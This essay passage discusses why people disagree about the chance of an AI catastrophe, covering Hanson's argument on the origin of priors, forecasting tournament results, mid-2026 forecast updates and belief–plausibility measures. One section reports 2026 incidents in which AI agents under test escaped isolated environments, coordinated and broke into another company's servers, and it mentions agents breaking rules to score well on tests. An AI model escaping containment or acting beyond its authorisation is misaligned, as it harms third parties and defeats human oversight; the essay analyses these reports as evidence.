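Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered whether the theorem could stop well-meaning people from acting on conflicting judgements. They especially doubted the assumption of identical priors, and thought people would also find it hard to make their honest probabilities common knowledge. The forecasters who debated AI risk for eight weeks in 2023 probably came about as close to common knowledge as people do, but their estimates still differed by a factor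 of more than a hundred. If they came close enough, the theorem implies that they had different priors or didn't update as ideal Bayesians would.

### Hanson's argument about the origin of priors

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2006) argued that people who know they have different priors need to defend how they came to have them. In his example, a person who firmly believes that fleas sing learns that she believes it because an experimenter altered her brain, and she could hardly go on trusting the belief after that.

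Hanson's other examples are less strange. Suppose one version of a gene makes people optimistic and another makes them pessimistic, and Clara and her brother Felix each had an even chance of inheriting either version. Optimists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and pessimists put it at 30%. Clara turns out to be a pessimist and Felix an optimist, although they have read the same books.

Hanson imagines an earlier Clara who doesn't yet know which version anyone will inherit. This earlier Clara has a "pre-prior", a set of probabilities about the world and about how people get their priors. Hanson then proposes a condition that he calls pre-rationality. Clara's prior should be what the earlier Clara would believe after learning which priors she and Felix had received:

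q(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E)

Here q is Clara's pre-prior, p₁ and p₂ are the priors she and Felix received, and E is any event, such as an AI catastrophe. The earlier Clara knows that inheritance has nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous. Learning that she will be a pessimist therefore gives her no evidence about AI, and she should give catastrophe the same probability as if she had learned that she would be an optimist. The real Clara's prior should then also be the same in both cases, so it can't be 30% if she is a pessimist and 1% if she is an optimist.

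To keep her 30%, Clara would have to think that which gene she inherited depended on the facts about AI. With these numbers, she would need to believe she had a 97% chance of inheriting pessimism if AI was going to cause a catastrophe, and only a 41% chance if it wasn't. She would also have to believe that Felix's gene provides no further evidence about AI once she knows her own, even though they inherited their genes from the same parents in the same way.

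Hanson makes the same point about two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Neither can consistently think that, whatever the size of the universe, they were just as likely to have had each other's priors. Each must believe that the process that produced her prior made it follow the truth better than her colleague's. Upbringing doesn't do much to justify this belief, because there is little reason to think some children are better than others at picking the truest attitudes to copy. If one child did learn more from the adults around her, Hanson would count that as a difference in evidence, not in priors.

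So people who agree closely enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior. However, Clara can't work out the right number from this argument. She and Felix might meet halfway, but Hanson's condition doesn't require it.

### Objections and permissivism

In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson reports that almost everyone who hears the argument seems persuaded. But few people could meet his condition. A woman might know that she would have believed in witches if she had been born in 1500. She would say that this other self was mistaken, and most of us would agree. Hanson's condition rules this out, because it lets her prior about witches differ only where the chance that witches exist really differs. It is also unclear why someone who finds that she has broken the condition should change her prior instead of her pre-prior.

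*Hansonian Pre-Rationality* gives the example of an AI whose optimism a drunk programmer set somewhere between −100 and +100. The AI would have good reason to distrust that setting, but it has to judge the programmer with the mind he gave it. If it discarded everything he had influenced, it would have nothing left to reason with. Humans are in a similar position, since nobody chose the tendencies they started thinking with.

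Permissivists object because they hold that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable opinion. Two doctors who look at the same scan might put the chance of a tumour at 10% and 20% without either making a mistake, perhaps because one cares more about catching every tumour and the other about avoiding false alarms. On this view, Clara needs to show only that her prior falls within the reasonable range, not that it had a better origin than Felix's.

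Opponents reply that if 10% and 20% were equally reasonable, a doctor could choose between them by tossing a coin, which is not a reliable way to assess a tumour. Permissivism is most convincing for small differences like this one. The sceptical and concerned forecasters of 2023 began with medians of 0.1% and 25%, and only a very lenient standard would count both as reasonable on the same evidence.

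Clara can therefore reject Hanson's condition and still learn something from his question. If she can't think of anything that would have made her intuition more accurate than Felix's, she should at least be less sure of it. Most intuitions about AI probably come from experience as well as temperament, so she can also ask which experiences shaped hers and how closely AI resembles them.

### What trained each intuition about AI

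In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people such as firefighters who make good decisions quickly. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough for its signs to predict what will happen, and that the expert must have practised in it for a long time with prompt, clear feedback. They also warned that confidence is a poor guide to an intuition's accuracy.

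A programmer's intuition that new code will fail on first use meets both conditions. She has run new code thousands of times and often seen it fail within seconds. AI systems are software too, and they often behave in ways their makers didn't intend. But engineers train modern AI models on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so the bugs she knows may be a poor guide to how these models fail.

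Her experience also covers only part of what someone needs to predict a catastrophe. She has learned a great deal about how often things fail, but almost nothing about how often failures can't be undone, because nearly all the bugs she has seen did little harm and she or a colleague fixed them. An engineer who launches spacecraft knows more about systems that can't be repaired after launch, but has seen far fewer attempts.

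Another intuition, that change will be gradual, comes from technologies that transformed the world slowly. Electricity took decades to transform industry, partly because owners had to redesign their factories around it. This pattern is real, but people get little practice judging it because a single technology can take most of a career to spread. They know the pattern mainly from history books written by people whose societies survived.

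As with electricity, businesses have to reorganise before they can make full use of AI, and laws and habits slow them down. But AI can do some of the work of improving and installing itself, which electricity could not. Someone who expects AI to follow the same historical pattern therefore needs a reason to think that people will keep doing the slowest steps.

The intuition about species comes from cases in which humans arrived somewhere new and large animals died out. Nobody acquired it by predicting the results of such arrivals and checking the predictions. There are also fewer independent cases than there seem to be, because humans caused the extinctions every time. AI would share those early humans' advantage in general ability. But mammoths didn't design humans, test them or decide which ones to keep, and humans hunted mammoths for meat. Many other species survived, which led one of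 the concerned forecasters in 2023 to lower her estimate.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions give little reason to trust any of these intuitions about AI catastrophe. The programmer's intuition is the best trained, but only for the claim that something will go wrong. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a subject where feedback on accuracy is slow and nearer events that can stand in for distant ones are hard to find. Researchers can still test people on questions that will be answered within a few years, and see whether those who do well tend to agree about the long term.

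### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change in four stages. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others forecast better. AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, the two groups hardly converged.

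By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened on four questions about AI progress. Three were about tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and the fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

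| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On average, the experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for the four questions would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that would count largely the same evidence four times, because a general improvement in language models probably led to all four results.

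However, both groups expected green technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts overestimated its progress by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Someone who generally expects rapid change would have done better than most on AI and worse than most on hydrogen.

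The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant did not beat the simple methods of assuming nothing would change or extending the current trend. This somewhat supports the intuition that the world changes slowly. But many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which such methods predict well. For AI, extending a steep trend can give a very different forecast from expecting little change.

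The institute also checked whether the most accurate near-term forecasters tended to agree about the risks by 2100, and found that they didn't. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Sceptics therefore can't defend a low estimate by pointing out that superforecasters made it, nor can concerned people dismiss it just because they did badly on AI benchmarks. But the scoring covered only 38 questions, so it could easily have missed a weak relationship.

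A mistake about speed should still affect a person's estimate of the danger if she thinks the two are linked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a more recent expert panel's median estimates of the chance, by 2100, of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The estimates were 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. By these figures, someone who had wrongly ruled out rapid progress should raise her estimate about fivefold. That is a large change, but the two sides' median estimates in 2023 initially differed by a factor of 250.

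### How forecasts had changed by mid-2026

The same panel shows that forecasters do respond to surprises about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026. The panel estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

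| Group | Average in 2025 | Average in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, so the gap between them halved in nine months. The superforecasters had also come to expect some developments slightly sooner than the experts did. Their median date for artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as affordable AI that outdoes top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, was 2047, while the experts' was 2050. Both groups gave these dates on the assumption that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed.

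About three quarters of the panelists stayed within one point of their first answer, and 11% moved down by more than a point. The panel may still be underestimating progress. In late April, AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person an hour and a half. The median forecasts for the end of the year were about three and a half hours, but before the survey closed, a new model had already passed three hours.

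These results count against the idea that sceptical forecasters have fixed intuitions about AI that no evidence can change, although the panel included different experts from those in the 2022 tournament. The results don't mean that superforecasters now share the concerned side's fears. People can think AI will be as important as electricity and expect it to do good, and 70% of the superforecasters thought its effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 58% of the experts.

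### What the incidents of 2026 should change

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment, coordinated with one another and broke into another company's servers. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had reached outside networks during tests. These incidents are the kind of evidence sceptics have often asked for, because real systems did something harmful that nobody had authorised.

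How far a person should change her estimate after such incidents depends on how likely she thought they were beforehand. A concerned reader who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 20% might have thought the incidents 95% likely if AI was heading for catastrophe and 70% if it wasn't. Her likelihood ratio is about 1.4, so she should rise only to about 25%. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% might have thought the incidents 60% likely in the first case and 10% in the second. His ratio is 6, so he should rise to about 0.7%. His estimate should grow by a larger factor because the incidents surprised him more, but the gap between the two readers still widens from about 20 percentage points to about 25.

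Another sceptic could fairly say that he expected accidents like these whether or not AI was heading for catastrophe. In the survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran just before the incidents, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, and the median expert 62%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Cyberattacks were among the causes they mentioned most often. But a sceptic who had said that AI systems only do what people tell them can't claim to have expected agents to attack a company on their own.

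People concerned about catastrophe can also read too much into incidents. If several incidents happened because companies trained agents in similar ways and isolated them poorly, they are partly the same evidence. An agent that breaks rules to do well on a test is far from being able to defeat humanity, so the incidents support some steps of the argument for catastrophe much more than others.

The reaction to the incidents is also evidence, because Carlsmith had predicted that an AI disaster would provoke a strong response, while Soares expected governments to waste any warning. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, told CBS News that the main incident was clear evidence that nobody yet knows how to build such agents safely. Anthropic brought in outside researchers to investigate its own case. But within two months, OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing their most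 advanced models. The incidents were smaller than the disaster Carlsmith had in mind, so they don't settle whether he or Soares was right.

Some people have said publicly that they changed their minds. In *It's worse*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) writes that he had been on the optimistic side and had argued for waiting until there was evidence of harm. After reading an independent analysis of the main incident, he decided that this evidence had arrived much sooner than he had imagined and that he had to update. He became more concerned, but we can't tell by how much. On the concerned side, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount the incidents at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post written a year after the book of the same name. Anyone whose estimate was already above 90%, as Soares's was, had little room to raise it.

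No published survey seems to have asked the same people for their probability of an AI catastrophe both before and after the incidents. The expert panel last answered that question between 19 May and 10 June. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, gives slightly earlier dates for when AI will take over programming, but those forecasts are about timing, not danger.

In September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced regular forecasts by four leading AI models. Their median forecast was higher than the experts' median in the spring.

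| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

This may not be a reaction to the incidents, because the forecasters are different and the questions were only similar. The models' estimates for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%. One model had recently matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark, but the 2022 tournament gives little reason to think that such skill carries over to catastrophes decades away. Repeating the expert survey would show more about how people reacted, especially if it included a question about what they had expected beforehand.

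### Belief and plausibility instead of one probability

Some of the disagreement may come from combining different kinds of doubt into one number. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that these numbers make vague intuitions look like measurements.

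In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes reporting uncertainty with two numbers, Belief and Plausibility. His example is a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The Belief in a star is 1/6, because at least one of the six sides has a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides could also have stars. Someone who judged only by the visible sides would give a star a probability of 1/3.

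For AI, an expert would divide her certainty into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C ÷ (C + N)

Lohn shows that two groups with the same Belief in catastrophe could still give probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, the figures the forecasters gave in 2023.

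| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | 17% | 33% | 50% | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Possible sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.05% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Possible concerned person | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

These two people would agree about how strong the case for catastrophe is, but differ about how strong the case against it is and how much anyone knows. Lohn doesn't claim that the real forecasters thought this way. From the reasons they gave, he expects that the concerned group also had a higher Belief, but nobody asked the forecasters for these figures. He recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

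The extra questions seem useful, especially for an official who hears "25%" and doesn't know whether it reflects a detailed case or near-total ignorance. The calculations are harder to rely on. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses to handle conflict. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify something nobody can measure.

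The method also leaves out each person's default. Someone with no evidence either way has a C and an N of zero, so the formula gives no probability. Nadia, who starts at 1%, and Tom, who starts at 40%, could both report complete ignorance and still disagree about whether to limit AI. With a Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of 99.85%, almost any threshold for action lies between them. A government that has to decide would still have to choose within that range, and its members' intuitions would probably influence the choice.

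### Whether the dispute is deep

The dispute over AI has persisted, and Fogelin took persistence as one sign of a deep disagreement. But the two sides have far more in common than the opponents and defenders of quotas in Fogelin's example. Both sides in the AI dispute express their views as probabilities, accept the same rules for scoring forecasts, and can say what evidence would change their minds. Superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's importance when it progressed faster than they had expected.

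In this respect, people who disagree about whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe are more like Fogelin's two baseball fans, who disagree about a player's record but know where to look it up. Unlike the fans, they have nowhere to look up the answer before they have to decide what to do. This makes the question very hard to answer, but it doesn't make the disagreement deep in Fogelin's sense, which requires a conflict over what would count as an answer.

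A smaller part of the dispute does come close to his description. Besides differing over how far to trust theory, people disagree about whether to compare AI with electricity or with the first humans to reach a new continent. Each side tends to defend its choice with cases it already considers relevant. A sceptic lists failed predictions of disaster, and a concerned person answers that none of them was about something more capable than people.

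Even this part can be partly tested. Researchers could collect old forecasts that relied on several steps of theory and compare them with forecasts that extended past trends. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. So the dispute seems to be mainly between people who have very different priors but share enough common ground to keep arguing usefully. It would look deeper if one side began to explain away every result it hadn't expected.
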